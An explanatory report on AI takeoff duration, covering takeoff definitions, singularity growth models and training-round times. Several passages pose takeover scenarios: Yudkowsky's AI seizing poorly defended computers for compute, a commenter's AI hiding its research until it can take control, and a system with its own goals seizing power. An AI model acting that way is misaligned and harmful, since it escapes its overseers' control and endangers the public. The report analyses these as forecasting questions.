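# How long a fast AI takeoff would last, and how much time would remain once it was recognised as inevitable

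## What counts as the start and the end of a takeoff

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI far beyond it. Writers disagree about whether one will happen and how long it would last, with estimates ranging from minutes to centuries. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they measure from different points. Two people who expect the same events can report very different lengths if one starts counting when AI can do a fifth of office work and the other when it can do all of it.

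### Good's argument and the self-improvement loop

The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The AI theorist Yudkowsky leaves out that proviso when he quotes the passage, and notes that many people have since questioned Good's certainty.

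Good's argument implies that machines would keep improving but not how quickly, because it doesn't specify how long a machine would need to design its successor or how much better the successor would be. His explosion also starts from an unusually high level, with a machine already far above any human, so it excludes the climb from ordinary human ability to that level. Good guessed that this climb would be short. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

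Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with Codex, a programming tool made by OpenAI. Programmers who use Codex finish their software a little sooner, so the next AI arrives a little sooner. Codex might do 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and later systems might do 5% or 50%. An AI able to do anything humans can do could do all of the work, faster than people and in millions of copies.

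At the low end of that range, the loop hardly matters. *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives the example of Google's search engine. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their hours searching, and search becomes 10% faster, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvements come about 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Google in this example is far from what Bostrom calls *crossover*, the point beyond which a system's further improvement is driven mainly by its own work rather than work that others do on it.

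The phrase "intelligence explosion" has come to imply speed, which Good's reasoning did not establish. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, "fairly rapidly", to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. A narrower definition is more useful for discussing how long a takeoff would last. It counts a takeoff as an intelligence explosion only if AI improving AI compresses years of progress into months or less, so a takeoff that lasts thirty years does not qualify.

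### Where different authors start and stop the clock

Bostrom measures takeoff in calendar time, from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning a machine radically more capable than people. Between those points, his curve passes through crossover and then the level at which a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises the chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

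In a February 2018 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. He defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves economic growth with no modern precedent. The test establishes the order of the two doublings but doesn't measure how many months a takeoff lasts.

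Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines Christiano's test and several alternatives. It generalises the test's four-year and one-year figures to the ratio between one doubling time of the world economy and the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, the ratios are 3 and 4. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. He calculates from historical estimates that the doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and that those between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. He reports a plausible ratio above 4 only around the agricultural revolution, a finding he takes from the research group AI Impacts.

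His own main measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to software and working habits would be profitable, and that organisations could make them within a year if they gave them priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as it takes to replace all the human workers in those tasks.

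Davidson calls this a *capabilities takeoff* and separates it from an *impact takeoff*, the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to its having a transformative one. He measures the impact takeoff as the time annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Either takeoff could be the faster one. Regulation might hold back the use of very capable systems for decades, so that a slow impact takeoff follows a fast capabilities takeoff. Or regulation might keep AI almost entirely out of the economy until a system with goals of its own seized power, and the whole impact would then arrive at once. Davidson considers impact more important and capabilities easier to forecast. He also warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist, which would make them a poor warning.

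In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Tobias Baumann, a researcher on long-term risks, objects to Bostrom's starting mark. He points out that machines have different strengths from people, and were superhuman at chess and Go while lacking common sense. By the time AI at least equals humans at every intellectual task, including those it is worst at, it will vastly exceed them at most. Human-level AI in that strict sense would therefore mark the end of the transition. Baumann suggests instead measuring the transition by the share of the world economy attributable to autonomous AI systems, from, say, 10% to 90%.

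| Author | Start mark | End mark | What the measure yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence | Calendar time: minutes to days (fast), months to years (moderate), decades to centuries (slow) |
| Christiano | None | None | An order of events: whether a four-year doubling of world output precedes the first one-year doubling |
| Davidson, capabilities | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Calendar time |
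| Davidson, impact | World output grows 5% a year | World output grows 20% a year | Calendar time |
| Baumann | AI contributes 10% of the world economy | AI contributes 90% | Calendar, economic or political time |

Bostrom's interval and Davidson's capabilities interval barely overlap, because Davidson's ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Someone could consistently expect ten years by Davidson's measure and ten days by Bostrom's, but a reader who saw only the two numbers would take them for rival forecasts. Davidson also considers a later endpoint, the year in which the world could run ten billion AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems able to do virtually all human cognitive work), because the collective ability of AI would then significantly exceed that of humanity. An interval that ends there is closer to what Bostrom had in mind.

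Agreeing on endpoints would not settle all the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive and finds that ambiguous definitions drive some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. Even so, definitions can make a large difference. In one survey of AI researchers it cites, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Those are arrival dates rather than takeoff lengths, but a takeoff measured to the later date would last 69 years longer than one measured from the same start to the earlier date.

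Baumann also questions whether calendar time is the right unit. If everything in the world moved twenty times faster during the transition, calendar time would understate how much happened. He therefore distinguishes physical time from *economic time*, which measures growth. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, so a takeoff during which it quadrupled would last forty years of economic time, even if it took only two calendar years. *Political time* similarly measures change in the relative power of people, institutions and values, using an average present-day year as the unit. Baumann thinks a takeoff could well be short by the calendar and still long when measured in economic or political time. For anyone who has to pass a law or retrain a workforce during the takeoff, the extra economic years help only to the extent that legislatures and training programmes also speed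 up.

### Length and smoothness

How long a takeoff lasts is a separate matter from whether progress during it is smooth or comes in jumps. An example that Davidson builds from made-up inputs shows why. He measures training runs in effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose that some weaker AI takes 10^30 operations to train and AGI takes 10^36, a gap of six orders of magnitude, and that the effective compute in the largest training runs grows at a continuous rate of 110% a year. The time *t* needed to cross the gap satisfies

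e^(1.1*t*) = 10^6,

which gives *t* ≈ 12.6 years. Now keep the growth rate and shrink the gap to half an order of magnitude. The crossing takes about one year. Progress follows the same smooth curve in both cases, with no jump anywhere, and only the distance between the marks has changed. The reverse combination is possible too, since three abrupt leaps spread over twenty years would make a long takeoff and a jagged one.

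Since Christiano's post, "slow takeoff" has often meant a smooth one, in which weaker AI systems change the world before the strongest arrive. The forum writer Raemon objected to this usage in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), and proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or else "soft" and "hard". One of Raemon's concerns was that policy makers who hear "slow" are likely to confuse the smoothness of progress with the time left before powerful AI arrives.

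Raemon's stronger claim, in the text narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2024), is that a smooth takeoff could well be faster in calendar time. In a smooth takeoff, AI at each stage helps make more AI, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. This reasoning is sound for the date of arrival. If AI begins to speed up research in year 1 on a smooth path and in year 8 on a sharp one, the process might finish in year 7 on the first and year 9 on the second. The smooth path then ends two years earlier, even though its takeoff lasts six years and the sharp one lasts one. "Faster" in Raemon's sense means that the end comes sooner, and people on the smooth path would still have had longer to see it coming.

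Measures based on output add to the confusion. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up so little of the economy that growth barely changes until the technology is nearly transformative, and then output leaps. That world could have a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though engineers working on the systems would have seen steady progress for years. "Short" and "long" avoid most of these problems for describing duration, and a "fast" takeoff is best understood as a short one.

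### Four dates

How much time people would have to act depends on both how long the takeoff lasts and when they realise it is happening, which may be at any point during it or after it is over. This report uses four dates to separate these questions. Bostrom, Christiano, Davidson and Baumann do not divide the subject this way.

*Onset* is the date the takeoff starts and *completion* is the date it ends, each by whatever mark an author states. *Commitment* is the first date from which nothing a named group could do would prevent completion. The group has to be named because a single company may lose the power to stop the takeoff well before a coalition of governments does. *Recognition* is the date on which a named observer has good grounds to believe that commitment has occurred.

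The takeoff lasts from onset to completion, and the time remaining is the part of that period after recognition. If onset falls on 1 January, commitment on 1 April, recognition on 1 June and completion on 1 October, the takeoff lasts nine months and the observer has four months left at recognition.

Belief that the outcome is inevitable is looser than recognition, since people can hold it without good grounds and at any time. The letters on this line mark four moments at which someone might come to hold it:

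```
   A     onset     B     commitment     C     completion     D
---+-------+-------+---------+----------+---------+----------+---> time
```

Good held his belief at A. He thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. A belief at B is a more harmful mistake, because the takeoff has begun and the observer concludes that nobody can stop it when the named group still could. At C the belief is true. If the observer also has good grounds for it, C is the date of recognition and the remaining time runs from there to completion, reaching zero at D.

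The line shows commitment after onset, but the definitions also allow the reverse order. If the named group has no means of stopping the research that leads to a takeoff, commitment comes first, and an observer might in principle recognise it before the takeoff starts. The time remaining would then be longer than the takeoff.

Davidson lists one measure close to this way of counting, though he says his model gives no straightforward prediction for it. It starts with AI that causes more than 30% of world leaders to realise that AI will be transformative, and ends with AI that gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. Realising that AI will be transformative is a much weaker belief than recognising that a takeoff is inevitable, because a head of government can be convinced that AI will transform the world and still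 believe, perhaps correctly, that governments can decide whether it does.

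## The view that a fast takeoff is effectively a moment

Some writers expect a fast takeoff to start, become inevitable, be recognised and finish so quickly that nobody could act between these stages. They accept that it would take some time, but they think its precise length would make no practical difference.

### Vinge and Yudkowsky on suddenness

The best-known statement of the view is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, prepared for a NASA symposium. He used "singularity" for the arrival of intelligence greater than human, after which he thought existing models of the future would have to be discarded. He expected it to come "faster than any technical revolution seen so far" and to overturn all the previous rules "perhaps in the blink of an eye". The event that set it off might surprise even the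 researchers responsible, and he imagined one of them protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. He wrote that the world would be in the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" after that event.

Vinge's reason was a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection, which tests changes on living bodies. People can test changes in their heads, which in Vinge's estimate solves many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He also imagined a prisoner whose keepers think a million times more slowly. If the keepers met for an hour, the prisoner would have 114 years to prepare for their decision.

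The essay is more hedged than its reputation suggests. Vinge wrote "probably" and "perhaps", and said he had only analogies for what would follow. He also measured the takeoff from a late point, when greater-than-human intelligence already exists. Before that, he expected years of visible symptoms, with automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs and the idea of a singularity becoming commonplace. Measured from Davidson's starting point of 20% of cognitive tasks, the same takeoff could last many years.

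Yudkowsky (2008) gave a more detailed argument in *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the exchange. The opposite of a hard takeoff is a soft takeoff. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes this as an AI improving itself over years or decades.

Yudkowsky began by comparing human and AI progress to simple and compound interest. An investor who keeps a fixed sum in bonds earns the same amount every year, while one who reinvests the returns earns more each year. Human brains are like the fixed sum, because they have hardly changed while they have improved technology. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking is like the investor who reinvests, because each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky concluded that such a process should either "peter out rapidly" or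 "go FOOM", his term for a runaway. A takeoff would be gentle only if the returns to further improvement diminished at exactly the right rate, which he compared to passing through a keyhole.

Yudkowsky also described ways in which progress could jump without any change in the AI's methods. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, which gives it 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement also benefits from the extra computing power. Yudkowsky contrasted the five million years in which hominid brains grew fivefold with an AI that might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Computers also take far more steps per second than neurons do, and he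 wrote that thought on Earth would have "suddenly dropped into computer time" if someone learned to use computers for high-grade thinking.

Yudkowsky declined to say how long any of this would take, because he thought that jumps and bottlenecks would make quantitative prediction impossible. A reader named Phil replied that, without numbers, Yudkowsky could not claim that a takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of a target is easier than predicting a path. Because the range of possible speeds is enormous and people can follow only a small part of it, he expected AI to be either too slow to matter or too fast to follow.

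That answer works only if AI is about equally likely to land anywhere in the range, and Phil gave a good reason to doubt that assumption. The process starts at human speed, because people do the early work and the human economy supplies the parts. It therefore has to pass through speeds that people can follow, and Yudkowsky doesn't establish how quickly it would. Another reader noted that the compound-interest equation allows any growth rate and contains no boundary between slow and fast.

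Events up to 2026 fit Phil's account of the early stage. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's measurement that by mid-August its research organisation was running coding agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday, while human steering remained important. Researchers in that position would notice AI taking over its own development, whereas Vinge expected it to come as a surprise. But a takeoff that starts gradually could still finish very fast.

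One commenter in the same discussion thought that people would also fail to react to a six-month takeoff, because the AI could probably stay hidden until it was able to seize control suddenly. People would then recognise the takeoff only at the end of the six months, when no time remained. This argument depends on concealment rather than speed. The AI would have to hide months of research and computing from the people who run its machines, and if someone noticed in the second month, the remaining four months would be a substantial amount of time.

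### Why the growth equation reaches infinity

The word "singularity" also has a mathematical meaning, which makes the idea of a moment more exact. In some models of self-improvement, capability becomes infinite on a definite date. Yudkowsky said he was not claiming this would literally happen, so his argument doesn't depend on it. The mathematics is still useful for working out how long the approach to that date would take.

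Li and colleagues start from the standard equation,

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*^(1+ε).

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *t* is time and *c* is a positive constant that sets the pace. The *excess exponent* ε (epsilon) is the difference between two opposing effects once AI does all the research. Better AI supplies more research labour, which raises progress by a power λ, but ideas get harder to find as software improves, at a rate β. So ε = λ − β, which is positive exactly when the *returns ratio* *r* = λ/β is above 1.

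To solve the equation, move everything involving *A* to one side:

*A*^(−1−ε) d*A* = *c* d*t*.

Then add up both sides from the starting level *A*₀ at time zero to the level *A* at time *t*:

(*A*₀^(−ε) − *A*^(−ε)) / ε = *c* *t*.

When ε is positive, the term *A*^(−ε) shrinks towards zero as *A* grows. The left-hand side can therefore never exceed *A*₀^(−ε)/ε, however large *A* becomes. It follows that *A* passes every finite level before the date

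*T*\* = 1 / (ε *c* *A*₀^ε).

Rearranging gives the whole path:

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ (1 − *t*/*T*\*)^(−1/ε).

At *t* = *T*\* the bracket is zero and *A* is infinite, which is called a *finite-time singularity*. If ε is zero, growth is exponential, so *A* eventually passes every level but never becomes infinite. If ε is negative, growth is slower than exponential.

The same result follows from counting doublings. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before it. When ε is positive, this factor is below 1, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total time.

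The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff reached a singularity of this kind decades earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that computing costs halve every four years while human scientists do the research. Once machines add as much research capacity again, the halving time falls to two years. The philosopher Toby Ord condenses the idea into a simple series. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, tells it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

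2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

This corresponds to ε = 1, for which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The time left after any doubling equals the length of that doubling. Two years remain at the end of year 2, and one remains at the end of year 3. After twelve doublings, computers are 4,096 times as fast and less than nine hours remain.

Solomonoff's full model also includes annual spending on AI computers. If that spending equals the cost, at starting prices, of matching the whole human computer science community, he puts the infinity 4.62 years away. With a tenth of that spending it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. All three paths end in the same kind of singularity, so a singularity at the end of a model is no evidence that the route to it is short.

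Very fast growth does not always lead to a singularity either. Ord's general test is to add up the time needed for each small gain in *A*, all the way to infinity, and see whether the total is finite. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, *A* eventually outgrows every exponential, but the total time is infinite, so there is no date at which *A* becomes infinite. People living through such growth might find it just as impossible to keep up with as a singularity.

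### How long the approach takes in one example

Li and colleagues illustrate the equation with ε = 0.39 and a starting growth rate that would double *A* every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. That rate is ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 a month, which is the value of *c* *A*₀^ε. The model diverges after

*T*\* = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months.

The first doubling takes 3.94 months because growth speeds up during it. If it takes 4.5 months instead, the date moves to 19.00 months. Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations and not forecasts.

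The solution above implies that 16.65 × *x*^(−0.39) months remain when *A* has reached *x* times its starting level. The values in the table come from this formula.

| Software quality relative to the start | Time since the start | Time left before the model diverges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16.65 months |
| 10 | 9.9 months | 6.8 months |
| 1,000 | 15.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 1 million | 16.6 months | 2.3 days |
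| 1 billion | 16.6 months | 3.8 hours |
| 1 trillion | 16.6 months | 15 minutes |

The length of the approach to the date of divergence depends on the level from which it is measured. On the same curve, growth from the starting level to a million times that level takes 16.6 months, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, while growth from a thousand to a million times the starting level takes about 32 days. Growth from a million to a billion times the starting level takes a little over two days, which is a fast takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

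"Effectively a moment" can only mean short compared with the time a particular group needs to respond. Under the example's formula, a group that needs a month has to start before the level reaches about 1,350 times its starting value, because after that less than a month remains before the model diverges. A group that needs only a day can wait until the level is well past a million times its starting value.

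Ord points out that economic models of this kind usually take *A* as a measure of computational efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and the levels in the table are not multiples of intelligence. A thousandfold rise means the same hardware does a thousand times as much work. The amount of work may be what matters for the speed of research, but the table doesn't show at which row AI becomes far more capable than people.

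The length is also very sensitive to ε. For a given starting growth rate, *T*\* is proportional to 1/ε, so cutting ε from 0.39 to 0.039 delays the divergence from 16.65 months to almost 14 years. The smaller value still produces a singularity, and the last part of the approach still takes minutes, but only after more than a decade of accelerating progress.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

*Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted the same equation to the history of world population. It used 24 estimates covering the years 0 to 1958, according to the mathematician Brad Willms, and the best fit had an excess exponent of about 1. On the fitted curve, population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

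Von Foerster and colleagues said in their subtitle that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed further assumptions, including that humanity would avoid large-scale disaster and develop an unlimited food supply.

The curve tracked world population well for decades. Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. The two diverged around 2000, according to the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?*. Starting from about 2.7 billion people in 1960, the curve gives roughly 180 billion for November 2025, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion. Li and colleagues observed in October 2026, a month before the predicted date, that the population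 was still finite.

Population growth slowed long before the total population fell below the curve. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the slowdown to the 1960s. With an excess exponent of 1, the annual growth rate has to equal one divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, which is about 1.5% in 1960 and 3% in 1993. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% and then declined. Because the total had been ahead of the curve, the shortfall took decades to show, and anyone who watched only the total would have thought the approach to infinity was on track long after growth had slowed.

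The failure shows that a curve's good fit over two thousand years doesn't justify extrapolating it to the point where it becomes infinite. It also casts doubt on the precision of such dates. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a singularity around 2100, more than seventy years later, also fits the population data reasonably well.

It doesn't show that AI research cannot accelerate in this way. The population curve depended on more people producing more technology, which supported still more people, and that loop weakened when population growth slowed. Alexander suggests that AI might restart it by turning money into researchers without waiting for births. Whether it would depends on the returns to AI research, and the history of population provides little evidence about those. The AI curve is also based on far less history than the population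 curve was in 1960.

### Where the model stops applying

The people who build these models don't expect anything to become infinite. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations become invalid as the infinity approaches. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes the infinity would really occur. He compares the curve to an exponential model of an animal population, which can be a good description for many generations before overcrowding turns the growth into an S-curve. Li and colleagues point to physical limits, which must eventually push the returns ratio below 1. In their model, there is no singularity if the rate of progress levels off at a maximum.

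This weakens the mathematical case for treating a takeoff as a moment. The shortest times in the table come from the part of the curve closest to infinity, where there is least reason to trust it. Suppose that software in the example can improve only a thousandfold before it reaches a limit. If it follows the curve up to that limit, it stops improving after 15.5 months, and the phases that would have taken days or minutes never happen. Those phases would happen if the limit were a trillion times the starting level. The height of the limit therefore matters more than the fact that the equation reaches infinity, and it cannot be worked out from the equation.

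Ord also points out, in the model's favour, that a curve that fits for only a short time can still cover an enormous range of capability, because so much of the growth comes near the end. A takeoff could therefore follow the curve through several rows of the table and leave it a few days before the divergence date. But the equation also treats improvement as continuous, with each gain speeding up research immediately. In practice, an AI has to finish building a better AI before the better one can contribute. If that takes some minimum time, the acceleration would stop before the final days or minutes.

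## The view that a takeoff must last because each round of improvement takes time

The growth equation leaves out the time that developers need to train a better AI and put it to work. Ord adds this time and finds that capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. This makes a singularity much harder to reach, though a very short takeoff remains possible.

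He calls the length of one round the *generation time*, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions. The reaction grows if each fission causes 1.0006 more on average, and dies out if each causes 0.9994. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* objects that this model of self-improving AI offers little insight into the time scale. The average determines whether the reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how soon each fission follows the last. That interval is short for neutrons but might be long for rounds of AI improvement.

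### Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite time

When someone puts a microphone near a loudspeaker, the howl of feedback builds up in steps, because the sound needs time to travel back to the microphone. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. A continuous equation describes this well enough, since the steps are so brief. The steps in AI development may last months, so Ord models them one at a time. Let *A*ₙ be capability after *n* rounds, and let *f*(*A*ₙ) be the gain from the next round. Then

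*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ).

Capability starts at a finite level and each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after any finite number of rounds, however quickly *f* grows. Infinite capability therefore requires infinitely many rounds. Whether they can all happen by a given date depends on how long each one takes. If *T*ₙ is the length of round *n*, the first *n* rounds take *T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₙ.

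By Ord's *singularity theorem*, *A* becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if the round times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. If the round times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, *A* can never rise by more than that sum, even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, all the rounds finish within the finite sum of the round times, and *A* passes every finite level before that time is up.

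Solomonoff's series of rounds lasting 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on meets both conditions, because the rounds add up to four years and each doubles the speed of computers. But if no round could take less than a week, at most 52 rounds would fit into a year, and *A* would always stay finite.

Ord uses two imaginary loops to show that meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. To put the loops in calendar time, let the first round of each take a year and let *A* start at 1.

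- In one loop, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. *A* rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. But 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum, so *A* never becomes infinite.
- In the other loop, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The round times now add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains still have an infinite sum, so *A* becomes infinite in the 101st year. One day before that, it has risen by only about 1,050.

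The loop without a singularity passes 1,050 after 22 months, while the loop with one takes a century to do so, so here too a singularity does not indicate a short takeoff.

### Why a shrinking doubling time isn't enough

It is easy to mistake the doubling time for the generation time. The doubling time depends on the size of the gains as well as the length of the rounds:

doubling time = *T*ₙ / log₂(*A*ₙ/*A*ₙ₋₁).

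A round that takes one second and doubles *A* has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply *A* by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Over the year, the doubling time falls from three months to 11 days and *A* rises 32,768-fold, but the rounds are no shorter, so only four more will fit into the following year. The doubling time can keep falling towards zero in this way without *A* ever becoming infinite.

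Growth of this kind is faster than exponential, because an exponential has a constant doubling time. The continuous equation that Ord uses to show growth without a singularity behaves in the same way:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*.

Write *L* for log *A*. The rate of change of *L* is the rate of change of *A* divided by *A*, so d*L*/d*t* = *L*. The logarithm of *A* therefore grows exponentially, and *A* itself grows as an exponential of an exponential:

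*A*(*t*) = *A*₀^(e^*t*).

This is finite on every date. Such an equation might apply if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form for the same reason, and because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

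In continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity only under narrow conditions, because any positive excess exponent ε produces a singularity. (Ord uses *r* for the whole power of *A*, so his *r* is 1 + ε and differs from the returns ratio. The two are nearly equal for the values that Li and colleagues use, at 1.39 and 1.386.) The conditions are much broader if each round of improvement has a minimum length. A gain proportional to *A*² produces a singularity in the continuous equation, but with rounds of fixed length it produces only the kind of growth that a continuous gain proportional to *A* log *A* would. Ord therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default for self-improving AI.

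### What a fixed delay does to the growth equation

Li and colleagues reach a similar result without dividing progress into rounds. They keep the continuous equation but assume that better software takes a time *D* to deploy. Today's research workforce then depends on the software of *D* months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software of today:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*(*t*)^(1−β) (*k* *A*(*t* − *D*))^λ.

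Here *k* converts software quality into research labour. If *B* = *A*^β, the equation becomes

d*B*/d*t* = *C* *B*(*t* − *D*)^*r*,

where *C* is a constant and *r* is the returns ratio. During the first *D* months, the right-hand side depends only on the level of *B* before the start, which is finite. *B* can therefore rise only by a finite amount in that period. The next *D* months depend on the first *D* months, so the rise is finite again, and the same reasoning covers every later period. Any fixed delay removes the singularity, no matter how large *r* is or how short the delay.

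If *r* is above 1, growth is still extremely fast. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* is multiplied by *r* in every period of length *D*. With a delay of three months and *r* = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.37 months. Doubling the logarithm squares *A*, so a millionfold improvement would become a trillionfold one. On the curve without a delay, the same increase takes 2.3 days.

The proof assumes that every improvement passes through the delay, and Li and colleagues say that it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect instantly. It also assumes that the delay stays fixed, and Ord notes that a singularity becomes possible again if the delay shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Li and colleagues' model leaves out shortages of computing power and data. They study another version in which ideas arrive at random times, but prove only that it doesn't reach infinity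 and leave its long-run growth rate open.

### How long a round takes now

The length of a round depends on what the AI is improving. The research organisation Forethought distinguishes loops that improve software, chip technology and chip production. It expects software to have the shortest delays, mainly from training new models, and chip production the longest, because it involves building factories. Ord's examples range from seconds, for changing a *scaffold* (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), to decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. He doubts that the loops lasting seconds could drive a takeoff on their own. An AI that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably run out of useful changes if nobody improved the model inside it.

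In the software loop, current training runs take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Once training ends, a company can use the new system in its own research almost immediately. Companies often wait weeks or months after training to release a system publicly, according to the research group Epoch AI, but this wait doesn't slow the loop if the company already uses the system internally.

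Epoch AI analysed 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because algorithms and chips keep improving while a run is under way. Its central estimate is that the trend would reach that limit in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. A singularity requires rounds of improvement to get shorter, which is the opposite of this trend.

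However, the trend is partly due to developers choosing to use long runs to train much larger models. A run of fixed size now takes far less time than it used to. The original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month. If all the site's chips could work efficiently on a single run, it would take about 31 hours.

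### Whether developers could keep shortening the rounds

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. A developer that doubles the efficiency of training can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson's median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If the developer uses one more doubling to halve training time, the whole cycle runs twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is proportionally largest in the most explosive scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two.

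That estimate assumes that training runs shorten gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also made simple spreadsheet models in which AI takes over all the research suddenly, while training is still slow and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. They give the number of months until capability becomes infinite:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
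|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

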